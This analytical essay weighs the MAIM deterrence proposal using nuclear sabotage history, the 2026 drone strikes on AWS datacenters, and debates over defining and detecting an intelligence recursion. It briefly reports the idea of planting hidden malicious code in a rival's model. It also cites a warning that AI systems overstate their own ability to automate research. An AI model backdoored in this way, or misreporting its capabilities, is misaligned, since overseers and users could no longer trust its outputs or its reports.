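The United States let China test its bomb, but governments have attacked several other nuclear programmes. Three months after American bombers struck Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts against Iran's programme. The longer such attacks delayed the programmes they targeted, the more the comparison supports MAIM.

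| Target | Attacker and date | Damage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water plant at Vemork, in German-occupied Norway | Norwegian saboteurs and American bombers, 1943–44 | Production equipment and much of the stock | A few months after the first raid; production ended after the bombing |
| Osirak reactor, near Baghdad | Israel, June 1981 | Reactor destroyed before it began operating | Iraq lost the reactor but was close to a bomb by another route ten years later |
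| Reactor at al-Kibar, Syria | Israel, September 2007 | Reactor destroyed shortly before completion | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, around 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Estimates run from almost nothing to two years |
| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran | Israel and the United States, June 2025 | Enrichment plants badly damaged, leading scientists killed | Early estimates ran from a few months to two years |

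### What each attack achieved

German physicists wanted heavy water for an experimental reactor, and the Vemork plant in Norway was the only large source within their reach. In November 1942 Britain tried to land troops by glider, but 41 men died and the plant was not damaged. Three months later a small Norwegian team wrecked the production equipment and escaped. German engineers had it working again within months, so American bombers attacked in November 1943. They killed about twenty Norwegian civilians and did little harm to the heavy-water equipment, but the Germans gave up on the plant and tried to move its stock of heavy water to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the stock across a lake, and 18 people died.

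The campaign took four operations over fifteen months, during a world war. It left the Germans short of heavy water for their last reactor experiment in 1945, which failed to sustain a chain reaction. But German officials had already decided in 1942 not to mount an industrial effort to build a bomb, so the raids probably did not prevent a German bomb.

Israel destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq, in a single raid. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. France agreed in principle to rebuild the reactor but withdrew in 1984, after years of war between Iraq and Iran and difficulties over payment. Iraq's dependence on a foreign supplier was therefore a major reason the reactor was never rebuilt.

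The Syrian case is the clearest success. North Korea had helped Syria build a reactor well suited to making plutonium, and Syria had hidden it from inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Israel destroyed the reactor and did not publicly acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, deny that he had lost anything. Syria cleared the site and did not strike back. Assad's government was fighting a civil war by 2011 and later lost the area to Islamic State, so nobody knows whether he would have tried again without the war.

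Stuxnet did much less. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that follows Iran's programme, estimated that the worm broke about 1,000 of some 9,000 uranium-enriching centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. American officials told David Sanger of The New York Times that the sabotage had delayed Iran's programme by eighteen months to two years. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence for a serious delay inconclusive and thought the attack might have helped Iran on balance.

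In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for twelve days, killing at least a dozen nuclear scientists, and the United States also struck Iran with its largest conventional bombs. Donald Trump declared the enrichment sites obliterated. A leaked early assessment from the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attacks had delayed the nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon said a week later that the delay was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be running some centrifuges again within months.

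These estimates partly measured different things, since restarting a few centrifuges is much easier than rebuilding an industry. They also depended on what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. After the attack, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was.

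The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again at the end of February 2026, eight months after the 2025 strikes. Nobody can now test the Pentagon's estimate, because the second war interrupted whatever rebuilding Iran would have done. But the return to war shows that the 2025 strikes had not resolved their dispute with Iran.

### Slower programmes and more determined governments

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Their statistical study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), found that states were more likely to do so when the two countries had fought before, when the country building the facilities was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policies diverged. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), they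 concluded that attacks had sometimes delayed a programme, but that the conditions behind the successes were unlikely to recur often.

The United States and China meet most of the conditions for considering an attack. They fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge, and Americans regard China as autocratic. This gives some support to the forecast that one of them would consider sabotage, but not to the forecast that it would work.

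Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that the attack on Osirak set off a covert nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had previously been drifting towards the option of a bomb without an organised effort to build one. After 1981 Saddam Hussein funded such an effort. It was badly run and had to use uranium enrichment, which was harder and slower for Iraq than making plutonium. Even so, Braut-Hegghammer judged that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later. Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

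The attack therefore slowed Iraq's technical work but strengthened its government's resolve. The same could happen with AI. Private companies lead AI development in the United States, and an attack on one of their datacenters might persuade Washington to start the crash programme that Hendrycks and his co-authors want to prevent. The response would depend largely on whether Americans learned who was responsible. Assad could pretend that the strike on Syria had not happened, but a company with shareholders and thousands of employees would find it difficult to hide an attack.

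Iraq also learned to hide its nuclear programme. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's own study of the 1991 campaign, reported that the target list included two nuclear sites when the bombing began. Inspectors later found more than twenty, so destroying every site on that initial list would still have missed most of the programme.

MAIM depends more on whether the *threat* of attack deters than on what bombing achieves, and these attacks don't settle that question. Iran kept enriching uranium through two decades of such threats, but American intelligence agencies believed that it had stopped designing a weapon in 2003 and had not resumed by early 2025. Fear of attack may have been one reason. Sanctions, diplomacy and the American invasion of neighbouring Iraq are other possible reasons, and the evidence does not separate their effects. If fear did keep Iran from building a bomb,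 this is the best nuclear evidence for Hendrycks and Khoja's milder claim that threats can steer a state away from the most dangerous methods.

Israel and the United States then attacked Iran, even though the United States had assessed that Iran was not building a bomb. This gives the proposal less support, because a threat restrains a government only if the government expects to be left alone when it complies. An AI power that studied Iran's experience might conclude that stopping just below a red line is the worst choice, because it invites an attack without providing the weapon.

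### Targets that could not answer with nuclear weapons

Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when these attacks took place. Their attackers were either already at war with them or confident of surviving any response. The leaders who considered attacking China in the 1960s, before it had a bomb, decided against it. The United States and China can now each destroy the other's cities, so an American or Chinese leader who openly attacked the other country would risk nuclear retaliation, which Israel did not face when it bombed Osirak.

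Two cases come somewhat closer. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor, the centre of an undeclared nuclear weapons programme. They did not damage it, and Israel did not retaliate. The other case is the covert sabotage of North Korea's missile programme. Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2017 that Barack Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the programme in 2014, eight years after the country's first nuclear test. Many North Korean missiles then failed, though Sanger and Broad could not tell how many failures were due to sabotage. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile in July 2017.

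The Korean case suggests that a nuclear power can secretly interfere with another's strategic programme without starting a war, but that the interference may achieve little. Hendrycks and Khoja can cite the first point in support of the lower rungs of their escalation ladder. The open bombing of Osirak, al-Kibar and Fordow destroyed far more than the covert attacks did, but it is weak evidence for what China would dare to do to the United States.

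The same tension runs through a list of possible Chinese actions that Delaney sets out in order of severity:

- cyberattacks on training runs and datacenters
- physical sabotage that nobody claims
- frequent assassinations of leading researchers
- conventional missile strikes on datacenters and the power grid
- nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure, or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that damage electronics across the country.

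He thinks the likelihood falls greatly down the list. The expected delay probably rises in the same order, and he suggests that high-altitude explosions could set AI development back by years. A developer could therefore recover fastest from the attacks that a nuclear-armed rival is most likely to make.

### How much of an AI project an attack could reach

Hendrycks and Khoja think the chips, buildings and supply chains behind frontier AI are easy to attack. Abecassis, in the MIRI critique, doubts that any attack could reach enough of the hardware. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. AI chips come in different types and belong to different organisations, and the operators could limit an attack simply by switching off the power.

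A little arithmetic shows why coverage matters. If an attack permanently destroys a share *f* of a developer's chips, and the remaining chips work as well as before, the remaining work takes

1 / (1 − f)

times as long. Losing 11 percent would stretch a training run of 100 days to about 112. Losing half would double it to 200 days, and only the loss of 90 percent would stretch it to 1,000. To delay a project by years, an attacker must destroy nearly everything or keep coming back.

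This assumes that damage is spread evenly. A datacenter that loses power or cooling may stop completely while most of its chips are unharmed, and the delay then depends on how long repairs take. That possibility supports Hendrycks's preference for disabling a power plant over destroying a building. Attackers could also cause a lot of disruption by hitting a few well-chosen targets, if the developer could not move its work elsewhere.

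Mazarr refers to hundreds of targets, while defenders of MAIM refer to only a few datacenters. Both could be right, because they are describing different aims. One attack might interrupt a particular training run, but to end a country's ability to start another, an attacker would have to destroy the many datacenters that normally serve customers and could switch to training. A government that wanted only to interrupt an intelligence recursion could succeed by attacking a few datacenters, at least until the developer moved the work.

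AI developers can also recover from sabotage by restarting from a saved copy of a model, whereas heavy water lost at Vemork could only be replaced by producing more. Abecassis acknowledges that developers might not notice damage at once, in which case they would lose more work.

Delaney suggests that an attacker could insert hidden malicious code into an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the government unable to trust the model for military work. Restarting would not fix this, because a developer that did not know when the tampering began would not know which saved copy was safe. Stuxnet was also meant, in a small way, to create doubt. According to Sanger, its designers hoped that Iranian engineers would blame themselves for the failures. Doubt about a model would not stop a company from selling it to ordinary customers, but it could delay the military uses that rivals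 fear most. A false claim of tampering might work once or twice before the target learned to ignore such claims.

### The strikes on Amazon's datacenters

Until 2026 the argument about bombing datacenters was theoretical. In early March, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, drones damaged three datacenters belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud computing company. AWS confirmed that two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged the third, in Bahrain (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*, Associated Press). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers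 Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

Iran was therefore attacking a supplier as an act of war, not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The attack is still evidence on several of the claims about vulnerability. The buildings were too large to hide. Their guards, fences and cameras were meant to keep out intruders and were no use against drones. A near miss was enough to disable a site.

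AWS had prepared mainly for accidental failures. It divides its network into 39 regions, each with at least three zones of datacenters that can take over from one another. The zones have separate supplies of power and water but lie within 100 kilometres of each other. If each of three zones had a one percent chance of failing on a given day, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing that day would be one in a million. Failures caused by a military attack would not be independent, because an enemy that can reach one zone can probably reach its neighbours.

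Christian (2026) makes this point in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, written for the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography. Christian describes the disruption as widespread, with effects outside the region, whereas Chan had called it localised and limited. The accounts differ partly because Chan wrote within days of the attack and partly because they emphasise different things. The consequences were severe for customers who relied on the Gulf sites but slight for most of Amazon's business.

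Recovery has been slow. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected this from the start because the damage was physical. In September AWS announced that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three Emirati zones, though it was still working on the other two. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) quotes AWS as saying it had "exhausted every option" to recover data in Bahrain that customers had not moved in time.

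Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles struck the Bahrain datacenter months after the March attack, and that Iranian state media called it "destroyed". If there was a second attack, it followed the pattern of Vemork, where the attackers returned because one raid was not enough.

Most of Amazon's Emirati customers resumed work in other regions from backups or from data that was still accessible. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. Haranas reports that it announced a $6 billion datacenter campus in Louisiana a few weeks before it gave up on restoring Bahrain. The campus costs about ten days of the year's planned spending. Iran put buildings out of use for more than six months but did not seriously slow Amazon.

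A frontier AI project might be less resilient than a cloud business. A customer's website can move to any region with spare machines, but a training run that fills the largest cluster in the world could move to few other sites. Computing capacity is scarce, as an executive at one of Amazon's partner firms told Haranas, and a datacenter can't be built in ten days at any price. On the other hand, Iran was firing across the Gulf at small neighbouring states, whereas Chinese forces would have to reach Louisiana, and the United States would regard an attack there as an attack on its homeland.

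The strikes have also encouraged protective measures that would weaken MAIM. Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE is considering underground datacenters. That is far from building them, and Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that heat and size make underground construction impractical for the largest sites. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, published the month after the first strikes, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) proposed making American AI more resilient in order to discourage attacks on it.

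### What a delay would be worth

Iran's experience partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that delay and the cost of protection can deter even if sabotage cannot stop a project. The country's best-protected enrichment plant, under a mountain at Fordow, had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, while the larger and shallower halls at Natanz were designed for around 50,000. Iran had to accept a much smaller plant to protect it, and American bombs still damaged it. But Iran carried on despite sabotage, assassinations and sanctions, for a prize worth much less than what Hendrycks and his co-authors expect from superintelligence. This fits the earlier calculation, in which sabotage alone had to succeed more than 95 percent of the time to deter.

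The value of a delay also depends on the size of the lead. Iraq and Iran were not racing their attackers for the bomb, so a year's delay only postponed the threat by a year. In an AI race, a much shorter delay could change who wins. In the earlier example, a recursion turned a six-month lead into a five-year lead. If sabotage delays the leader by three months before the recursion begins, that later lead shrinks to two and a half years, and a six-month delay eliminates it.

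This is the best reason to think that imperfect sabotage could matter more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. But it makes sabotage more attractive to the state in second place without making it a better deterrent. Delaney notes that an American effort to defend against attacks could give China time to catch up. If it did, China might well start the recursion itself, which Hendrycks and his co-authors want neither side to do.

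Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a world in which the threat of sabotage keeps AI development slow on all sides. They think it could be stable only while projects remain easy to see and to sabotage, as they probably are today because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. Security would also have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough to let rival governments in. They say more research is needed on how long it would take to replace chips, datacenters and models. Amazon's experience is one data point on datacenters, and it suggests that replacing them takes many months.

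Suppose the leader loses three months out of every six to sabotage. The leader then advances at half speed, and an undisturbed rival would close a six-month gap in a year. If the leader sabotages the rival just as effectively, both advance at half speed and the gap in progress stays the same. The rival now needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's current position, so the leader has twice as long to run its recursion before the rival can begin one.

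## Whether a forbidden AI project could be defined and seen

A government that wants to deter a rival's AI project has to decide what the rival must not do, and then find out whether the rival is doing it. Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear states found both tasks easy. The history of nuclear detection mostly supports them on launches and explosions, but much less on the secret building of bombs, which is the closer parallel to an AI project.

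### What nuclear monitors saw and missed

A nuclear explosion leaves traces that cross borders. It shakes the ground, and above ground it also spreads radioactive dust and gives off a double flash of light. On 3 September 1949, five days after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Scientists confirmed that the dust came from a nuclear explosion, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. After a 1963 treaty pushed most tests underground, seismic stations did much of the detecting. Vela satellites, first launched that year, watched for explosions in space and later for flashes in the atmosphere. Both superpowers also built radars to detect missile launches, as well as satellites that sensed the heat of rocket engines.

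These systems raised false alarms and also missed nuclear tests. In September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash far south of Africa. A panel under Jack Ruina of MIT concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many intelligence analysts thought it was. In 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly judged the alarm to be false. In 1997 American officials suspected that an earthquake in the Arctic was a Russian nuclear test. In May 1998 the American government learned of India's nuclear tests from India's announcement. Two days later India announced two more, smaller explosions, which foreign seismic stations had not detected.

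Forecasting the first Soviet bomb was harder than detecting it. Three days before Truman announced the Soviet test in 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first bomb.

Countries have also built bombs, or the means to make them, without outsiders noticing. South Africa made six and revealed them only in 1993, after dismantling them. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its best-known nuclear site, and the plant's size astonished them. American intelligence missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and in 2002 wrongly concluded that Iraq had restarted it.

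Wildeford and Delaney call the red line against new nuclear powers "quite clear and visible". It is fairly clear, because the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb, which gives inspectors a quantity to measure. But South Africa, North Korea and Iraq show that outsiders often can't see a country crossing the line. MAIM would forbid building an AI system, so its supporters should expect these problems rather than the easier one of detecting an explosion.

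### Choosing the act that triggers sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter "destabilizing AI projects" but do not define the phrase precisely. Their clearest example is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. In a social media post that David Abecassis quotes in his critique for MIRI, Hendrycks called this "an example red line". He expected it to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

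A company could move from AI-assisted research to a recursion without a visible break. Suppose AI systems do half of its research one year, 80 percent the next and 95 percent the year after, while a few people still approve each new model. If a rival objects at 80 percent, the company can truthfully answer that humans are in charge, but if the rival waits until no humans are in charge, it may be too late. Abecassis calls this "salami slicing", the tactic of advancing in steps too small to justify a response.

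Scientists have already tried to draft such a prohibition. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a statement agreed in Beijing that "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." This would forbid an accidental recursion but not one ordered by a government, which is the case MAIM is mainly about, because the government would have approved it.

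Measurements of AI progress show how gradual the approach has been. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes in about half of its attempts. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives these approximate figures for leading models, the last from early 2026.

| Year | Model | Human time for a task the model completes half the time |
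|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

The last figure is 1,440 times the first, or between ten and eleven doublings. A government could have set the limit at any of these doublings, but it would have had trouble explaining why a model that can do 40-minute tasks is acceptable and one that can do 80-minute tasks justifies an attack.

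### Abecassis's checklist and the case for an earlier line

Drawing on Michael Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence, Abecassis lists seven conditions that a threat must meet and doubts that MAIM meets most of them.

| Condition | His assessment of MAIM |
|---|---|
| Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | A recursion is so close to the danger that a response may come too late |
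| The deterring state can monitor the line | Even developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do |
| It can communicate the line clearly | The paper does not define it precisely, and progress is gradual |
| It is able to carry out the threat | Sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| It is willing to carry out the threat | Open attacks carry high diplomatic and military risks |
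| The threatened cost outweighs the gain | A delay is a small cost beside world dominance |
| The deterred state responds to costs and benefits | Caution may help, but fear or ambition may lead leaders to gamble |

He thinks MAIM's main defect is that it lacks a clear line that rivals can monitor. One remedy would be to forbid the abilities that make a recursion possible instead of the recursion itself. Abecassis sees three obstacles. AI abilities tend to advance together, so a company building a better programming assistant will probably also build a better AI researcher. Developers cannot say in advance how good a model will be at a particular task. And a model can become much more capable after its main training, when developers refine it further or give it better software tools, so a model that was within the limit when tested might later exceed it.

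He would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the amount of computing power concentrated in datacenters. Governments can count chips and see large buildings, so this limit would be the closest equivalent to the IAEA's kilograms of uranium. He accepts that it would delay some benefits of AI, because it would be meant to prevent advanced AI development altogether.

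Barnett and Scher offer a line between these extremes, such as a ban on training any model that reaches a set level of hacking ability. They ask how much computing power each dangerous ability requires, since a government that knew this could monitor chips instead of models. The amount will keep changing as training methods improve. Suppose a limit of 100,000 chips is just low enough to prevent some ability today, and training becomes three times as efficient each year. After two years, about 11,000 chips would be enough to produce that ability. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would outlaw datacenters that companies had built legally.

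An early line is also hard to make credible. American and Chinese companies already run very large datacenters for ordinary customers, and a threat to bomb those would seem mad to most people. Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. His proposal would require governments to fear AI much more than they have shown so far.

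In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere. The researchers had noticed the same dilemma. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is supposed to prevent. Another worried that a red line would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late. The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured making companies disclose more.

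### Whether a vague line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to respond. They add that if a recursion turns out to be too late a trigger, the inspections recommended under MAIM would let states agree on an earlier one.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws often use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. They suggest that states could start with a vague line and clarify it in regular talks as AI develops.

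A threat can be vague and still work, but in the examples of cyberattacks and Taiwan, only the response is uncertain. Hackers who shut down a power grid know they are attacking a country, even if they don't know how it will respond. Washington does not promise to fight for Taiwan, a policy Abecassis uses to illustrate deterrence, but everyone would recognise an invasion. A laboratory that gives its AI systems a little more independence each month may never do anything its own managers consider hostile. The law also uses vague terms such as "reasonable", but people learn what they mean from the thousands of cases courts have decided. There might be only one dispute over a recursion, which would leave no later case in which to apply its lessons.

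Vagueness could still help if it made governments keep well away from the danger. That requires each side to know roughly what worries the other. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that when he brought up the idea of an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, people thought it impossible or years away. Officials who share that view would not take a warning about it seriously.

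### What the evidence of late 2026 shows

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI systems could choose and interpret experiments as well as human experts. It gave 20 models eight research problems, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model to a new purpose. Each model proposed experiments in words, and a separate AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and the standard was the best human attempt on each problem.

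Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time a model and an expert needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model scored 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Since December 2025 the best models' score had doubled about every three months, which would multiply it by 16 in a year. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the quality of the results, they found no acceleration. That measure had doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, which multiplies it by about 1.8 a year.

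AI had therefore overtaken the experts in one important part of research, and nothing happened that a foreign government could have noticed. A rival would have been alarmed if it was watching the first measure, but not if it was watching the second, which showed steady progress. A government could not have enforced a precise limit either. If it had banned models with a score above 2, even people with free access to Opus 5.5 could not have said whether the model broke the rule, because the 95 percent confidence interval for its score runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

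Other evidence suggests that AI was still some way from a recursion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies, arguing that AI agents have succeeded mainly on narrow tasks with easily checked answers. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that TasteVal's problems were of that kind.

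Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise" about its ability to automate research. If so, a spy who stole an AI agent's own account of its work might conclude that a company was much closer to a recursion than it was.

Epoch AI, the research group that published Owen and Bye's results, has also divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. Full recursion would be a 5 on every task. A government could set its red line at some lower total, but the ratings are judgements, and a rival would make its own. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

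The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Hendrycks and his co-authors had imagined a tenfold speedup. If they were right that this would be dangerous, a rival government would have to decide whether to act earlier, at a speedup of two, four or eight times.

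Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could not name a turning point either. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast "since roughly this summer".

### A waiting period as a red line

Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. In a passage reproduced in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he describes AI self-improvement as "a broad spectrum of activities", from everyday uses of AI that companies adopted years ago to models that build their successors without human understanding. He wants "a principled way to draw a line" between them. Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, thus accepts the critics' description of the problem but thinks it can be solved.

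His solution is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model, during which a company could not use it to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment, covering "the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability, in which case the waits would add 84 days in all.

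A waiting period has a large advantage as a red line because it replaces an argument about how autonomous the research is with a date and a forbidden use. It would also give rivals some warning, since a new model could not be used immediately to develop its successor. But fourteen days is short. The United States took 25 days to publicly announce the first Soviet nuclear test, and an explosion is far easier to recognise than the end of a training run.

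Someone would still have to judge whether a model advances the frontier, and whether a project aims to improve abilities or safety. A foreign government would also have to know when training ended and which model each team was using, which it could learn only from the company's internal records. In any case, Anthropic's promise is not a precedent for MAIM, because nobody threatened the company to get it.

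Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that supports longer waiting periods. He estimates that, if companies complied throughout, a 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. These rough forecasts suggest that the rule would give rivals a little more time to look but would not remove what they feared.

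### Arnold's argument about observability

Even a clear definition of a forbidden AI project is of little use if a rival cannot see who violates it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He considers MAIM a valuable starting point but thinks the United States and China would often misread each other.

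Arnold worries that American analysts could err in either direction. They might see China buying large numbers of chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Sabotage would then hit a harmless project and invite retaliation. Or the analysts might overlook a powerful new way of designing models, and China would reach superintelligence before anyone tried to stop it. Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors.

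**Governments may watch the wrong things.** Chips, computing power and datacenters are easy to count, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. Arnold gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and equipment than American companies used for comparable models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

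The example is good evidence that analysts can misjudge efficiency, but weaker evidence that a recursion could stay hidden in a small building. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between computing power and performance on standard tests. If that holds, a recursion would need a large datacenter, and satellites would find it. Satellite images could not show what the chips were doing, because the same datacenter could serve customers one week and run a recursion the next. Counting datacenters would therefore produce more false alarms than missed projects, at least until efficiency improves a great deal.

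The world also learned how good R1 was because DeepSeek released it. A rival could not test a model that its developer kept for its own use. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research to themselves, for reasons including competition and the shortage of computing power. Only a fifth expected public release.

**Progress may be too fast to follow.** A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign intelligence agencies understood it. Like Mazarr, Arnold thinks the fear of waiting too long would push both sides towards striking first. How serious this problem is depends on how long a recursion lasts. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years. The evidence from 2026 fits the longer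 estimate better so far, since AI was speeding up research but could not yet take it over. It is weaker evidence of how long the last stage would take.

**There are many places to watch.** Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. He thinks China can spy on its rival more easily, because American companies have been careless about security and the United States is an open society. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which helps American analysts, but their laboratories are harder to infiltrate. If he is right, China could threaten to sabotage an American recursion more credibly than the United States could threaten a Chinese one, and deterrence would work mainly in one direction.

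**Spying can make matters worse.** A spy who learns how close a company is to superintelligence may also steal the means to build it. Each side would try to keep the other's spies out, and might spread false information to make its own progress look slower. It is unclear whether either side would tolerate the other's espionage for the sake of stability.

Opportunities for spying may also be shrinking. Arnold described American security as "shockingly lax" in August 2025. In November 2026, according to The Straits Times, Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had good reasons to fix them, including the danger of theft, but each fix could also remove a way that a foreign government might have checked for a recursion.

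Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race for these dangers, not MAIM. But a state that relies on sabotage has to act on what its spies report, so their mistakes harm it more than they would a state that relies on defence.

### How many alarms would be wrong

A fairly good detector may not be good enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an intelligence agency checks 500 large datacenters four times a year, for a total of 2,000 checks, and forbidden research is going on in 1 percent of them. The agency's methods raise an alarm in 90 percent of the forbidden cases and 5 percent of the innocent ones.

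The agency will catch 18 of the 20 forbidden cases. It will also raise 99 false alarms, which is 5 percent of the 1,980 innocent cases. Of its 117 alarms, 99 are wrong, or about 85 percent. In general, if *b* is the share of checks in which something forbidden is happening, *d* the chance of detecting it and *f* the chance of flagging an innocent case, the share of alarms that are wrong is

f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db].

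| Case | Forbidden cases (b) | Detected (d) | Innocent cases flagged (f) | Alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1% | 90% | 5% | 85% |
| Fewer innocent cases flagged | 1% | 90% | 1% | 52% |
| Almost no innocent cases flagged | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Forbidden projects are rarer | 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 98% |
| Forbidden projects are common | 10% | 90% | 5% | 33% |

If MAIM works, few governments will attempt a forbidden project, so *b* will be low and most alarms will be false. Governments should therefore trust any single alarm less as deterrence improves.

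A second check would reduce false alarms. If the agency re-examined all 117 cases with an independent, equally accurate method, it would confirm about 16 of the 18 real ones and only 5 of the 99 false ones, so about 23 percent of the remaining alarms would be false. But it would miss nearly 4 of the 20 forbidden projects instead of 2, and the second check would take time. The two methods would also have to be independent, but a satellite image of a new power station and a record of a large chip order may both have the same innocent explanation.

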